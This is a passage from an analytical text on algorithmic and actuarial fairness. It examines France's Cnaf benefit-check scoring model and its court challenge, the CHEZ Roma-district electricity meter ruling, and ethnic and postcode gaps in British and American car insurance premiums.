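These weights multiply. The following three invented examples use the newer sub-model and assume that a household with none of the listed risk factors has a 10 percent chance of a large overpayment, or odds of 1 to 9. A cashier whose hours vary earns a little under the minimum wage, gets €500 a month in benefits including a top-up of €260, and has moved on and off RSA twice. Her odds are 1.8 × 2.6 × 1.8 ≈ 8.4 times the baseline, or a chance of about 48 percent. Her neighbour has no earnings and has lived on RSA without interruption. Only the total amount of his benefits raises his odds, and his chance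 is about 17 percent. A couple who both work, earn more than twice the minimum wage and receive €150 a month have a chance of about 3 percent.

The score is highest for people whose income is low and unstable, because they have the most to declare and the most chances to make a mistake, so it does not simply rise with poverty. Cnaf makes the same point in its defence, and the odds ratios support it. For households below twice the minimum wage, income makes little difference to the score once the model accounts for which benefits they receive.

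Some variables are less specific than their names. In the older sub-model, households that declare receiving child support have an odds ratio of 1.9, but so do households that declare receiving none. Both are compared with people who made no declaration about child support in the previous two years. The variable therefore mostly identifies people who file quarterly income forms, who are recipients of RSA or the wage top-up. This makes it a proxy for benefit receipt, although the model already includes both benefits.

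### The claim that economic data are unavoidable

French law prohibits discrimination based on economic vulnerability. In social security, however, a 2008 law lets an agency justify even a direct difference in treatment if the aim is legitimate and the means are necessary and appropriate. Cnaf accepts that its variables on income and benefits raise an issue of direct discrimination, the only ones in the model that do. Their legality therefore depends on whether Cnaf needs them.

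Cnaf set up an ethics committee in March 2025, with outside experts, associations that represent benefit recipients, board members and its own staff. A working group of this committee discussed the issue on 4 November 2025. According to Cnaf's minutes, *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), using economic data is unavoidable because a large share of benefits, especially those most prone to error, is means-tested. The only alternative the group saw was to select files at random, with the same probability for everyone, which would mean giving up targeting and therefore the model.

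Cnaf has to hold data on income because benefits are means-tested, which is also why mistakes about income lead to overpayments. But low income does not have to raise anyone's chance of being checked, because Cnaf could use the data to calculate payments and still choose which files to check at random. Economic data are therefore unavoidable only for an agency that has already decided to target its checks, and there are more ways to target them than the group considered.

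One is a **stratified random check**, in which the agency divides households into a few broad groups and selects at random within each, checking a larger share of the groups where overpayments are common. According to Cnaf's figures, about 7 percent of households, or 966,000, receive a wage top-up above €250 a month, and 42 percent of them have a large overpayment. As a rough estimate, Cnaf would have found about 70,000 large overpayments if it had drawn all 166,000 checks at random from this group, compared with about 30,000 if it had drawn them at random from all households.

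Checking only people with a large top-up would leave everyone else unchecked. Suppose Cnaf drew half the checks from this group and half from all other households, of whom about 16 percent have a large overpayment. It would find about 48,000 large overpayments. The chance of being selected would be about 9 percent a year for people with a large top-up and 0.6 percent for everyone else. This method still uses benefit receipt, so the working group is right that targeting can hardly avoid it altogether. But it uses only one fact, which Cnaf could explain in a sentence, and nobody would face a near-certain check because several mild risk factors coincided. It would also answer a concern that a committee member raised in October, recorded in Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), about people whose low scores let them escape checks of this kind entirely.

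The score may well find more than 48,000 overpayments, and Cnaf would then have to weigh the extra ones against the heavier burden on the people at the top of its list. Cnaf plans to compare the new model with two simpler methods, a plain lottery and a selection of the households with the largest benefits. Neither is a good test of whether the model is necessary, because the lottery does no targeting and the other method would focus even more directly on how much people receive. The comparison should also include a stratified lottery.

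Elsewhere in French social security, the national health insurer already uses both a score and random selection to choose which recipients of free or low-cost supplementary health cover to check, according to the Défenseur des droits' *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026). The random checks show whether the score still works and which variables need revising.

Random selection can be worse for the poorest households. Cnaf points out that households with no income would face more checks under a lottery than under its score, because they have less to declare and so make fewer mistakes. In the example above, a lottery would benefit the cashier and leave the neighbour worse off.

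### Targeting the rules that cause mistakes

Checks could also target complicated rules instead of economic position, as the model already does to some extent. Having a child over 19 raises the score because the child may have started earning or may soon be too old for some benefits, and a student who asks to keep a housing benefit over the summer may have moved out. Similarly, the Défenseur des droits considers variables harder to justify when they describe a stable condition, such as family status, than when they record a change that can cause an overpayment.

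Cnaf could go further and build a model from events alone. Three of the 11 variables in the newer sub-model measure economic position directly: total benefits, the amount of the wage top-up and income. The other eight include moves on and off RSA, self-employment, children's ages and corrections to income forms. Many of these are more common among poor households, so an event-based model would still select those households more often, but it would no longer penalize them for the amount they receive. Cnaf could use the 12,000 files it already has to measure how much less accurate this model would be.

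Part of the penalty comes from the target. Cnaf explains that people who receive more in benefits are mechanically more likely to exceed a threshold set in euros. A household that wrongly receives €90 a month for six months has gained €540 and does not count, even if it was entitled to nothing. A household that should receive €1,400 a month but gets €1,500 for the same period does count, although its payments are only 7 percent too high. Cnaf can reasonably reply that the amount of money lost is what matters to public finances, but the weight on benefits then reflects both a choice about which errors to look for and evidence about who makes them.

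The working group asked what would happen if the threshold were €1,000. The answer was that Cnaf would have to build a new model, which would take a disproportionate amount of work. This is hard to accept, because a logistic regression on 12,000 files is a small job by current standards, even if reviewing the variables takes longer. A legal test of necessity is also supposed to establish whether another design would do less harm.

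### What pre-filled declarations can prevent

The most attractive alternative is to prevent the mistakes. Pre-filled forms spare people much of the work of calculating what to declare. They have already changed the model, and the newer sub-model no longer includes the amount of RSA or the variables for family allowances and child support. Cnaf expects the reform to reduce overpayments considerably, but the full effect will not show until March 2027 because checks look back two years.

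Pre-filling covers wages and benefits, but the figures sometimes arrive late. Self-employed people still have to report their own earnings, and Cnaf told its ethics committee that it still has to rely on people to disclose whether they live with a partner. An earlier reform also gives reason for caution. When France began to calculate housing benefit from the same monthly income data, limitations in the data led Cnaf to use three income bases with different reference periods instead of one. People had to declare more than before and overpayments rose, according to a report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

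The reform also added a variable to the model. It raises the odds by 2.9 if a household has lowered its pre-filled income on at least two forms, by more than €150 a month on average, and the specialist unit has not verified the change. Cnaf told the committee that such corrections are rare and usually wrong. But the files used to build the model date from before the reform, when forms were not pre-filled, so Cnaf must have estimated this weight from gaps between what people declared and what employers reported. Someone who forgot part of her wages on a blank form may be quite different from someone who sees the official figure and says it is too high. Until Cnaf has data on real corrections, it is penalising people for using a right to object without knowing how often they are correct.

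### How far risk explains the checks on single parents

The model has no variable for single parents, and 98 percent of them fall in the reference category of the variable for the couple's employment, which neither raises nor lowers their score. Single parents are still heavily over-represented among the highest scores, and the working group spent much of its meeting discussing them.

In Cnaf's figures, 31 percent of single-parent households have a long and large overpayment, compared with 18 percent of all households. Single-parent households account for 27 percent of such overpayments, which implies that they make up about 16 percent of all households (0.27 × 18 ÷ 31 ≈ 0.16). About 16 percent of other households must then have such an overpayment, so single-parent households are about twice as likely to have one.

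In the 2018 model, they accounted for 43 percent of the top 5 percent of scores and 49 percent of the top 1 percent. The equivalent numbers for every 100,000 households are as follows.

| | Single parents | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| All households | 15,700 | 84,300 |
| With a large overpayment | 4,900 | 13,100 |
| In the top 5% of scores | 2,150 | 2,850 |
| In the top 1% of scores | 490 | 510 |

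Single parents were therefore about four times as likely as anyone else to be in the top 5 percent, and about five times as likely to be in the top 1 percent, although their average risk was only twice as high. If the offices checked each group in proportion to its share of large overpayments, 27 percent of the checks would fall on single parents instead of 49 percent.

This does not prove that the score is wrong. Picking only from the top of a ranking magnifies differences between groups, as it did with the lender's threshold in the section on causal models. A rough calculation suggests that this could explain the whole pattern. Suppose the tendency to have an overpayment follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, with the curves far enough apart to produce rates of 31 and 16 percent. If the score captured between half and two-thirds of the variation within each group, single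 parents would make up about 39 to 43 percent of the top 5 percent and 49 to 55 percent of the top 1 percent. The real figures, 43 and 49 percent, are within those ranges.

In the same calculation, a score that captured all the variation would give 34 and 41 percent. So better information about each household should make the checks less concentrated, because the score would depend less on circumstances that single parents share. Pre-filling provides some evidence for this, since the share of single parents in the top 5 percent is 40 percent in the newer sub-model.

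The results of checks would be better evidence. If 70 percent of both the single parents and the other recipients in the top 1 percent of scores have a large overpayment, the score treats equal risks equally. If the figure is 55 percent for single parents and 70 percent for the others, the score overestimates the risk for single parents, and some of the checks on them are unjustified. The working group's minutes do not include this comparison, which would be more useful than any of the figures they do include.

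Even an accurate score burdens people who have made no mistake. Suppose 70 percent of the single parents in the top 5 percent have a large overpayment, and so do 70 percent of the other households there. The remaining 30 percent are 645 single parents and 855 other households. These are 6 percent of all single parents without a large overpayment and 1.2 percent of all other households without one. A single parent without a large overpayment is therefore five times as likely to be on the list as another household without one, because her circumstances resemble those of people who were overpaid.

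A committee member observed in October that no algorithm can satisfy every standard of fairness at once, so Cnaf has to choose. One standard is that people with the same risk should face the same chance of a check, in which case the difference in risk may justify all of the concentration of checks. Another is that households whose payments are correct should bear the burden equally whatever their family type, and under that standard the difference in risk doesn't justify any of the fivefold gap. The first standard is reasonable when a check is a brief request for a document, but much less convincing for home visits, which the offices reserve for the highest scores.

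The working group also noted that single parents' share falls as the offices check more people, to around 50 percent at 138,000 checks and to between 40 and 43 percent at 690,000. Cnaf expects to carry out more score-based checks, since pre-filling frees up staff. If checks rose from 138,000 to 690,000, the number of single parents on the list would rise from about 69,000 to between 276,000 and 297,000, or from about 3 percent of them to about 13 percent, even though their share of the list would fall.

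### Errors, fraud and the burden of a check

The model predicts overpayments, whatever their cause. Fraud also requires intent, which the Défenseur des droits considers impossible for any automated system to detect. Only 7 percent of the score-based checks in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud, but these checks accounted for 26 percent of all the fraud that the offices found.

Labelling an error as fraud changes what a household has to pay. Offices normally go back two years to correct a mistake, but in cases of fraud they can go back further, add penalties and refuse to write off any of the debt. The Défenseur des droits found that the line between an honest mistake and fraud remains unclear in practice, and that offices tend to rely heavily on the inspector's first findings. A model that sends more inspectors to one group will therefore produce more fraud findings in that group, even if everyone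 is equally honest.

Being checked is a burden in itself. People have to find documents, answer questions about their private lives and wait for the outcome, often fearing that they will lose money they live on. Inspectors can ask banks for account statements. One office told the Défenseur des droits that it allows unannounced home visits to establish whether a claimant lives with a partner, a question that single parents are especially likely to face. The health insurer begins its checks by obtaining 12 months of bank statements for the whole household, and finds an anomaly in only about 8 percent of cases.

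This is a different kind of harm from the refusals in credit and housing. A rejected borrower loses the loan, but a check does not take away a benefit the household is entitled to, and may reveal that it should have received more. A household that repays an overpayment is returning money it was not entitled to, though repayment can be very hard on a low income. Some people may also stop claiming because they fear checks. An estimated 34 percent of people entitled to RSA do not claim it, and the Défenseur des droits sees the stigma of possible fraud accusations as one obstacle. That is plausible, but the Défenseur cites no estimate of how many people do not claim for this reason.

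The Défenseur des droits also asserts, without sufficient evidence, that most people who are checked have neither made a mistake nor committed fraud. It cites the 49,000 fraud findings from 2.5 million checks in 2024, but that figure does not include honest mistakes.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

In 2024, La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and 14 other organisations took Cnaf to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court (case 498440). Ten more have since joined. A submission published by ANAS, a social workers' association and one of the claimants, says they are contesting a decision of 16 September 2024, when Cnaf's director in effect refused their request to stop using the score by not answering it.

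According to a court submission by La Quadrature du Net (2026), the claimants mainly argue that the scoring is a forbidden automated decision, is disproportionate to its purpose, and discriminates both indirectly and directly.

The first argument relies on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied it to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a score and the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend.

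Cnaf insists that a human still decides whom to check. The working group was less confident and warned that a court might still classify the process as automated if the score proved decisive. It took some comfort from the 2018 model, under which 37 percent of the households that scored 0.9 or more went unchecked for the next twelve months. This is weaker evidence of human judgment than it seems, because a household could go unchecked without anyone assessing its file. Offices had to wait 12 or 18 months between score-based checks on the same household, and inspectors plan visits around travel. The group also noted that the offices check almost every household in the top 1 percent of scores.

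The Défenseur des droits's observations during its visits suggest that the answer depends on the type of check. For on-site checks, a local manager picks from the high-scoring files using their own criteria, without national instructions. For document checks, which make up two-thirds of the score-based ones, the manager requests as many files as the office needs to meet its annual financial target and then has to check all of them, with some exceptions, such as files checked recently. It is hard to see what the manager decides in these document checks, but the claimants would still have to show that a request for documents affects people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. That is easier to show for home visits, but there Cnaf has the better argument about human judgment.

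On discrimination, Cnaf publicly argues that its aim of paying people the right amount is legitimate, that its limited staff make targeting necessary, and that its method is appropriate because it is transparent, uses representative data and excludes the most sensitive variables. It adds that without a score, inspectors might choose files according to their own prejudices. That is a good argument against letting inspectors choose, but not against a lottery. The claimants reply that an internal Cnaf study from 2025 acknowledged discriminatory effects, according to a coalition statement published by the trade union federation Solidaires. Cnaf prefers the term "over-representation", which it told the ethics committee is a statistical finding and not a value judgment.

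In its April 2026 report, the Défenseur des droits criticised France's health, pension and farm social security funds for giving only a rough justification of why their targeting is necessary and appropriate. Those funds could not provide an analysis of which groups their scores select. The ombudsman left Cnaf's algorithm out of that part of the report because the case was pending, but it intends its method of assessment for all such algorithms and expects an agency to show how much its targeting adds. Cnaf has explained why each variable predicts overpayments, but not why it needs the variables on economic position when variables on events and changes might predict them nearly as well.

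The court had also asked the Défenseur des droits for its views on Cnaf's algorithm, which the ombudsman will publish only after the ruling.

The new model complicates the case because Cnaf no longer uses the version that the claimants first challenged. As a fallback, the claimants argue that the director's refusal became unlawful after he made it. They also point out that Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of its current code in a submission of 20 January 2026, five days after publishing a new version of the algorithm on its website (La Quadrature du Net, 2026).

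The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, so that the answer would apply across Europe. A referral could settle whether the SCHUFA ruling, which covers a bank's decision to refuse someone, also covers a public agency's decision about whom to investigate. The case was still pending when the Défenseur des droits completed its April report.

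## Residence as a measure of risk: Bulgarian electricity meters and car insurance by postcode

Cnaf ruled out address when it built its new score, but other organisations rely on it. A Bulgarian electricity company hung meters out of reach in districts where it expected tampering, and car insurers charge people more if they live where claims are high. Both practices apply to everyone in the area, including people who have never tampered with a meter or made a claim.

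### The meters in Gizdova mahala

Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa. In 1999 and 2000 her electricity supplier, CHEZ, put every meter in the district on concrete pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, compared with 1.70 metres in other districts. CHEZ said that people in Gizdova mahala had damaged meters and connected themselves to the grid illegally. Nikolova thought CHEZ was overcharging her, but she could not read her meter to check. On written request, the company would send a vehicle with a lifting platform so its staff could read the meter for her, or she could pay for a second meter indoors. These facts come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015).

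At the hearing, CHEZ's lawyer told the judges that engineers chose where to raise the meters by looking at the district. The engineers did not know anyone's payment record, and customers could not appeal, according to an account on the law blog EU Law Analysis (2015).

In 2010, Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission found indirect discrimination based on nationality. After a court annulled that decision, the commission found in 2012 that there had been direct discrimination based on Nikolova's "personal situation", a ground in Bulgarian law, because of where her shop was. This came close to protecting residence itself. When CHEZ appealed, an administrative court in Sofia treated the case as one about Roma ethnic origin and sent ten questions to the EU court. The EU's Race Equality Directive does not cover residence, so Nikolova could win under it only if her claim was based on ethnic origin.

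### A complainant who was not Roma

The Sofia court had assumed that Nikolova was Roma. She told the EU court that she was not, but it held that this made no difference. Most language versions of the directive forbid worse treatment "on grounds of" ethnic origin without specifying whose. The EU court concluded that the directive also protects people outside an ethnic group who suffer the same disadvantage alongside its members.

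Without this rule, measures aimed at whole areas would be hard to challenge, since few districts have only one ethnic group and each complainant would have to prove her own origin. The court also held that a mixed population does not clear the company. Some Roma lived elsewhere and had low meters, and some non-Roma in Gizdova mahala had high ones, but the relevant comparison was between districts. All customers of one distributor in an urban area are in a comparable position regarding access to a meter they can read.

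### Direct or indirect discrimination

The EU court interprets the law and leaves the facts to national judges, so it explained how Sofia should decide. The practice was direct discrimination if CHEZ introduced it, or kept it, for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. Several facts pointed that way:

- CHEZ had raised meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma.
- According to the commission, it had said in other cases that Roma committed most of the tampering.
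- It had produced no evidence of tampering when the Sofia court asked, calling it common knowledge.
- It had imposed the measure on every resident for many years, which suggested that it saw them all as potential thieves.

If the Sofia court found these facts sufficient to presume discrimination, CHEZ would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity. It could not defend direct discrimination by showing that high meters worked.

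If CHEZ instead persuaded the Sofia court that it had looked only at a district's record of tampering, the criterion would be neutral on its face. The measure would still be indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it, because it fell mostly on Roma. The Court of Justice added that the disadvantage need not be especially serious to count.

In practice it is hard to tell whether a company is responding to a district's risk or to its residents' ethnicity. A company that believes Roma steal electricity will also believe that Roma districts are high-risk, and its engineers may sincerely say that they considered only the district. If CHEZ had recorded illegal connections in every district and raised the meters wherever the rate passed a fixed threshold, it could have shown that ethnicity played no part. It would also have found out whether any non-Roma districts passed the threshold.

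### What CHEZ would have had to justify

For indirect discrimination, the court set out the proportionality test in some detail:

1. **Aim.** Preventing fraud, protecting people from electrocution and keeping the supply secure are all legitimate.
2. **Evidence.** CHEZ had to show how much tampering there had been and why a major risk remained. The court said some 25 years had passed, although its own account dates the Dupnitsa meters to 1999 and 2000.
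3. **Suitability.** Putting meters out of reach probably does reduce tampering.
4. **Necessity.** The measure fails if a less restrictive one would work. The commission said that other distributors had returned meters to normal height, and the press had described meters that report tampering remotely.
5. **Balance.** Even if nothing else worked, the harm must not be out of proportion to the aim. Residents had an interest in checking their consumption and in receiving electricity on terms that did not stigmatise them.

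The court thought it seemed to follow that CHEZ could not justify the practice, but left the final assessment to Sofia.

The last step is the hardest to satisfy when a measure treats a whole neighbourhood alike. Suppose 60 of a district's 600 households tamper with their meters, ten times the rate elsewhere. High meters stop the 60 but put the other 540 under suspicion. The higher rate helps CHEZ's case at the second step, but the Court of Justice also told the Sofia court to consider that most residents had done nothing wrong and were not responsible for what others did, an objection that even accurate statistics about the district can't answer.

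A rival supplier's experience cast doubt on whether the high meters were necessary. According to a 2015 post on EU Law Analysis by one of Nikolova's lawyers, EVN had put meters back at a normal height in a large Roma district, where customers paid 95 percent of charges. But a high payment rate does not rule out theft, because electricity that bypasses the meter never appears on a bill.

The Sofia court never gave a final ruling. In January 2016 CHEZ adopted a plan to try other kinds of metering, and the next month it began installing accessible smart meters for more than 900 households, including Nikolova's, according to the Justice Initiative, which represented her (*Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*). A meter that reports tampering identifies the household concerned, so a supplier with such meters no longer needs to judge by district.

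### How an insurer prices an area

An insurer starts with two numbers for each area, how often people claim and how much the average claim costs. Suppose it insures 2,000 cars in a district for a year and receives 120 claims averaging £4,000. The expected cost per car is

frequency × severity = (120 ÷ 2,000) × £4,000 = £240

One serious crash could move this figure a lot, so insurers blend it with figures from a wider region. A common formula is

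estimate = Z × local cost + (1 − Z) × regional cost

where Z, the credibility of the local data, is the square root of the number of claims divided by the number needed for full reliance. If the insurer needs 6,000 claims, Z is √(120 ÷ 6,000), or about 0.14. With a regional cost of £180, the estimate for the district comes to about £188. Most of the price therefore depends on claims made somewhere else.

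Car insurance premiums can depend as much on how zip codes are grouped as on local claims. California lets insurers group zip codes that have too few claims, according to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, the methodology of a 2017 investigation with Consumer Reports. Grouping can give a risky zip code the lower average of its neighbours, so its residents pay less than people in an equally risky zip code that has enough claims to be rated separately.

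Location can affect claims directly. Theft, dense traffic and street parking can raise the cost of insuring even a very careful driver. *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, a study by the Washington, D.C., insurance regulator (DISB), points out that wealthy areas probably have better paving and lighting. But an area's claims also reflect how its residents drive, so a careful driver pays for the neighbors' driving too.

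### British premiums and claims costs

In 2022 the charity Citizens Advice compared eight postcodes and found that car insurance cost at least £280 more where many people of colour lived than in mainly white areas. It reported that crime, deprivation, accidents and population density could not explain the difference, but eight postcodes are too few to rule out these four factors because they overlap so much.

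The charity also used data on more than 18,000 people who had come to it for help with debt. Hann, Lynn and colleagues report in *Discriminatory Pricing* that the people of colour among them spent £250 a year more on car insurance than the white people. In a 2024 update with 20,495 clients, the gap was £307 after adjusting for gender, age, income and disability. That calculation didn't adjust for claims or location, so it can't show whether insurers overcharged these drivers or expected them to cost more to insure.

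The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, had better data. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by FCA researchers Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, analysed 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024. The researchers matched each policy to census figures for a neighbourhood of 1,000 to 3,000 residents, then compared premiums for policies with the same expected claims cost, as forecast by the insurer. They also adjusted for age group, type of policy and whether the area was urban.

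| Area | Residents from minority ethnic backgrounds | Average premium | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

The difference for Luton was almost £300 before adjustment. Barakov and colleagues suggest that operating costs, extra caution where data are scarce, or risks missing from the forecasts could explain the difference that remains after adjustment.

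The remainder may be larger than the table shows. The regression results in Barakov, Barrett and colleagues' *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity* imply that, at the same expected cost, a premium would be about 19 percent higher in an area with only minority residents than in one with only white residents. Applied to Luton, these results give a difference of about £46. The city figures may be lower because they also adjust for unmeasured features of each area.

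Insurers' forecasts can also hide an overcharge if they overestimate the cost of claims in minority areas. The researchers therefore compared forecasts with actual claims and found a roughly constant gap, except in the tenth of areas with the most minority residents, where it was slightly larger. When they left out policies with no recorded payout, actual costs rose faster than forecasts as the minority share increased, which is the opposite of what overestimation would produce. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because actual claims were missing or zero for 53 percent of policies.

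There is less evidence about poverty, which is not a protected attribute in Britain. University of Bristol researchers obtained over 1,000 quotes for a 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, changing only where she lived. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025) reports that she would pay 15 to 20 percent more in deprived areas, an increase that the researchers could not directly attribute to risk factors. The design isolates the effect of the address on price. But a quote does not show how much the insurer expects to pay out, and the FCA found that expected costs rise strongly with the share of people on low incomes. The FCA's researchers added deprivation to their main model, but it had little effect, partly because the data were patchy. Their analysis would be worth repeating with deprivation as the main subject.

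### What insurers and regulators answered

The Association of British Insurers replied to Citizens Advice that its members never use ethnicity, and that drivers in the same postcode who differ only in ethnicity pay the same (The Independent, *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*). That is a good answer to a charge of direct discrimination, but the charity's *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance* suggests that the pricing may be indirect discrimination. CHEZ also treated everyone in Gizdova mahala alike. Since January 2024, Britain's Equality Act has had a rule on who can complain similar to the one in the CHEZ case, so a white driver in Luton could in principle challenge a premium that puts her minority neighbours at a disadvantage.

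An insurer would be in a much stronger position than CHEZ was. It has claims records, while CHEZ had only "common knowledge", and it does not accuse anyone of theft by charging a higher premium. Drivers can also compare prices, whereas Nikolova could not switch to another company to get a lower meter. The FCA's findings would help an insurer justify most of the price difference, but not the unexplained part.

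The British government's Motor Insurance Taskforce published its final report in December 2025. According to Financial Institutions News, the taskforce recommended that the FCA could consider limiting the risk factors that insurers use, or requiring them to publish their pricing models. The recommendation does not itself restrict pricing by postcode. The taskforce then ended its work, according to the FCA's *Information on motor insurance taskforce* (2026).

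### American comparisons

ProPublica compared liability premiums for the same driver across zip codes with similar losses. The driver was a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry, and the measure of losses was insurers' average payout per car in each zip code. Among risky zip codes, 33 of 34 insurers in Illinois charged over 10 percent more on average in minority areas than in similarly risky white ones. So did 21 of 25 in Missouri, 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California.

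State Farm charged 19 percent more in minority zip codes across Illinois, but showed no gap within Chicago. This is partly because a 1972 law requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout the city, so drivers in Chicago's safer districts help pay for cover in its riskier ones. The statewide figure may mostly reflect a difference between Chicago and the rest of Illinois.

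An industry group called the findings flawed, according to Claims Journal's *Report Says Minorities Living in Urban Areas Pay More for Car Insurance* (2017). ProPublica's analysis is limited because it used the combined payouts of all insurers, and a single company's customers may be riskier or safer than average. ProPublica could check this for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in California. With those figures, the gap at a Nationwide subsidiary grew from 14 to 21 percent. This result goes against the criticism, but it covers only one company.

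Washington, D.C., does not let insurers price by location, yet its insurance regulator, DISB, found that Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year and white drivers $705. The study covered policies for one driver and one car from 2019 to 2021. Adjusting for age, driving record, type of cover and several other factors reduced the gap only from $326 to $271. Credit scores and discounts for owning a home or paying for the full year in advance may explain much of the rest, but DISB did not have the data to test this.

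Black drivers' claims cost 2.38 times as much as white drivers' on average. In the subset with claims data, insurers paid out 60 cents for each dollar of premium from Black drivers and 36 cents for each dollar from white drivers. At the white drivers' ratio of claims to premiums, the average Black driver's premium would have been about $1,690 instead of $1,024. The ban on pricing by location may partly explain the difference, since it spreads the cost of high-claims districts across the city, but nobody can say how much without figures from before the ban.

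The insurers' association NAMIC said this study did not support the idea of unfair discrimination, while Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024) called for changes to end the unfairness it found. NAMIC wants prices to match risk, and by that standard Black drivers in the study paid too little. The consumer group looked instead at what people pay for insurance the law requires them to buy.

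### Telling place, driving and wealth apart

Suppose the average driver costs an insurer £400 a year in district A and £300 in district B. The insurer could learn a lot about the £100 gap from customers who move between the two. It could also use telematics devices, which record how someone drives, to compare people in each district with the same mileage, hours and braking.

| What explains the gap | A driver who moves from A to B | Drivers with the same habits |
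|---|---|---|
| The place itself | Cost falls to £300 | Gap remains |
| How residents drive | Cost stays at £400 | Gap disappears |
| Residents' wealth | Cost stays at £400 | Gap remains, but not between people of equal wealth |

Wealth can matter even if everyone drives equally well, because a rich driver may pay to repair a dented door herself instead of claiming. The real gap between two postcodes probably reflects both the place and the people who live there. If drivers who move from postcode A to postcode B cost the insurer £60 less afterwards, and those who move the other way cost £60 more, the place itself probably accounts for about £60 of the gap. The insurer should look at moves in both directions, because someone who moves for a new job may also start driving less.

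Ethnicity calls for a different test because DISB does not regard race as a cause of higher risk. One sign that address is standing in for ethnicity would be premiums that exceed claims by more in minority districts. If the gap is £150 in mainly minority districts and £100 in white districts with the same claims, something other than risk accounts for the £50 difference. The insurer may be taking advantage of residents in areas where people get fewer quotes, which it could do without knowing anyone's ethnicity. Comparing white and minority drivers on the same streets would also help. If their claims are equally high, the address predicts risk for both groups and isn't merely a stand-in for ethnicity.

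Neither regulator could separate these explanations. The FCA had no data on how individuals drive and knew only the ethnic make-up of each neighbourhood. The D.C. study inferred each driver's race partly from their address, so it is poorly suited to distinguishing the effect of race from the effect of place. Insurers are better able to separate them because they know when customers move and some already collect telematics data, but someone would still have to ask drivers their ethnicity.

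Telematics could replace a judgment about the district with one about the individual driver, as smart meters did for electricity customers in Dupnitsa. It works less well for theft, because careful driving does not protect a parked car. The case for pricing theft cover by area is stronger than the case for charging someone more because her neighbours drive badly. The D.C. regulator also warns that telematics could make racial gaps worse.

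### Actuarial fairness and compounded injustice

Insurers usually defend these prices by appealing to **actuarial fairness**, the principle that each customer should pay the expected cost of her own claims, plus a share of expenses. This spares customers from subsidising strangers' risks, and a driver who rents a garage can get a lower price. Prices that ignore risk can also drive away the safest customers, which raises premiums for those who stay.

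That last point is weaker for car insurance, which drivers have to buy. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* describes Otis Nash, a Chicago man with two jobs who struggled to pay $190.69 a month for his insurance. He said that without a car he could not get to work or pay his rent.

A deeper problem is that no driver has a single expected cost. An insurer might expect the same woman to cost £400 a year based on her postcode, £330 once it knows her mileage and £280 once it has data on how she drives. As with a lender's forecasts, each figure is an average for a group of people like her. Actuarial fairness requires the insurer to charge her expected cost but doesn't specify which group to base it on. If the insurer uses only her postcode because better data would be expensive, she pays £120 a year more than she would if it had data on her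 driving.

Even an imperfect price based on postcode is often closer to the cost of insuring a driver than a uniform price, and competition often rewards insurers who find the careful drivers. But this justifies pricing by postcode only until a better measure of risk is available at a reasonable cost. The EU court similarly asked whether CHEZ could have used less restrictive means.

Deborah Hellman argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017) that we have a general duty not to compound earlier injustice, and that some neutral practices with unequal effects are wrong because they compound it. Better data would not remove this objection. Her earlier article, *Is Actuarially Fair Insurance Pricing Actually Fair?* (1997), examined the insurance of battered women. A woman whose partner beats her may well be a higher risk, but an insurer that charges her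 more for that reason makes her pay for his violence.

The argument applies to some neighbourhoods. Suppose banks and landlords once kept Black families out of most of a city, and the city then neglected the roads and policing where they lived. An insurer that charges their children more because of the potholes and thefts is using the results of that injustice as a reason to leave them worse off. The insurer's figures may be accurate, but Hellman (2021) stresses in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that more accurate data does not reduce this kind of unfairness.

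In the FCA's results, about £270 of the £300 difference in Luton was associated with expected costs and other measured factors. The part that reflects cost is acceptable under actuarial fairness, but it could be unfair under Hellman's argument if past discrimination helps explain where people live or how risky those areas are. There should be less disagreement about the unexplained £28, because if no difference in cost explains it, it is unfair under actuarial fairness too.

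### Who pays when the law bans a factor

The most serious reply to Hellman is that a ban would make other drivers pay more, since repairs and injuries would still cost the same, and most of those drivers had no part in the original injustice. Suppose 1,000 drivers live in district A and 4,000 in district B, with expected costs of £400 and £300 per driver, as before. If the law requires one price, the insurer has to charge everyone £320. Drivers in A save £80 each and drivers in B pay £20 more.

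Both areas have poor and better-off drivers. Suppose 700 drivers in A and 800 in B have low incomes. The ban moves £80,000 from drivers in B to drivers in A. Low-income drivers in A gain £56,000 of this, and better-off drivers in A gain the other £24,000. Low-income drivers in B lose £16,000. Low-income drivers as a whole therefore gain a net £40,000, half the amount moved.

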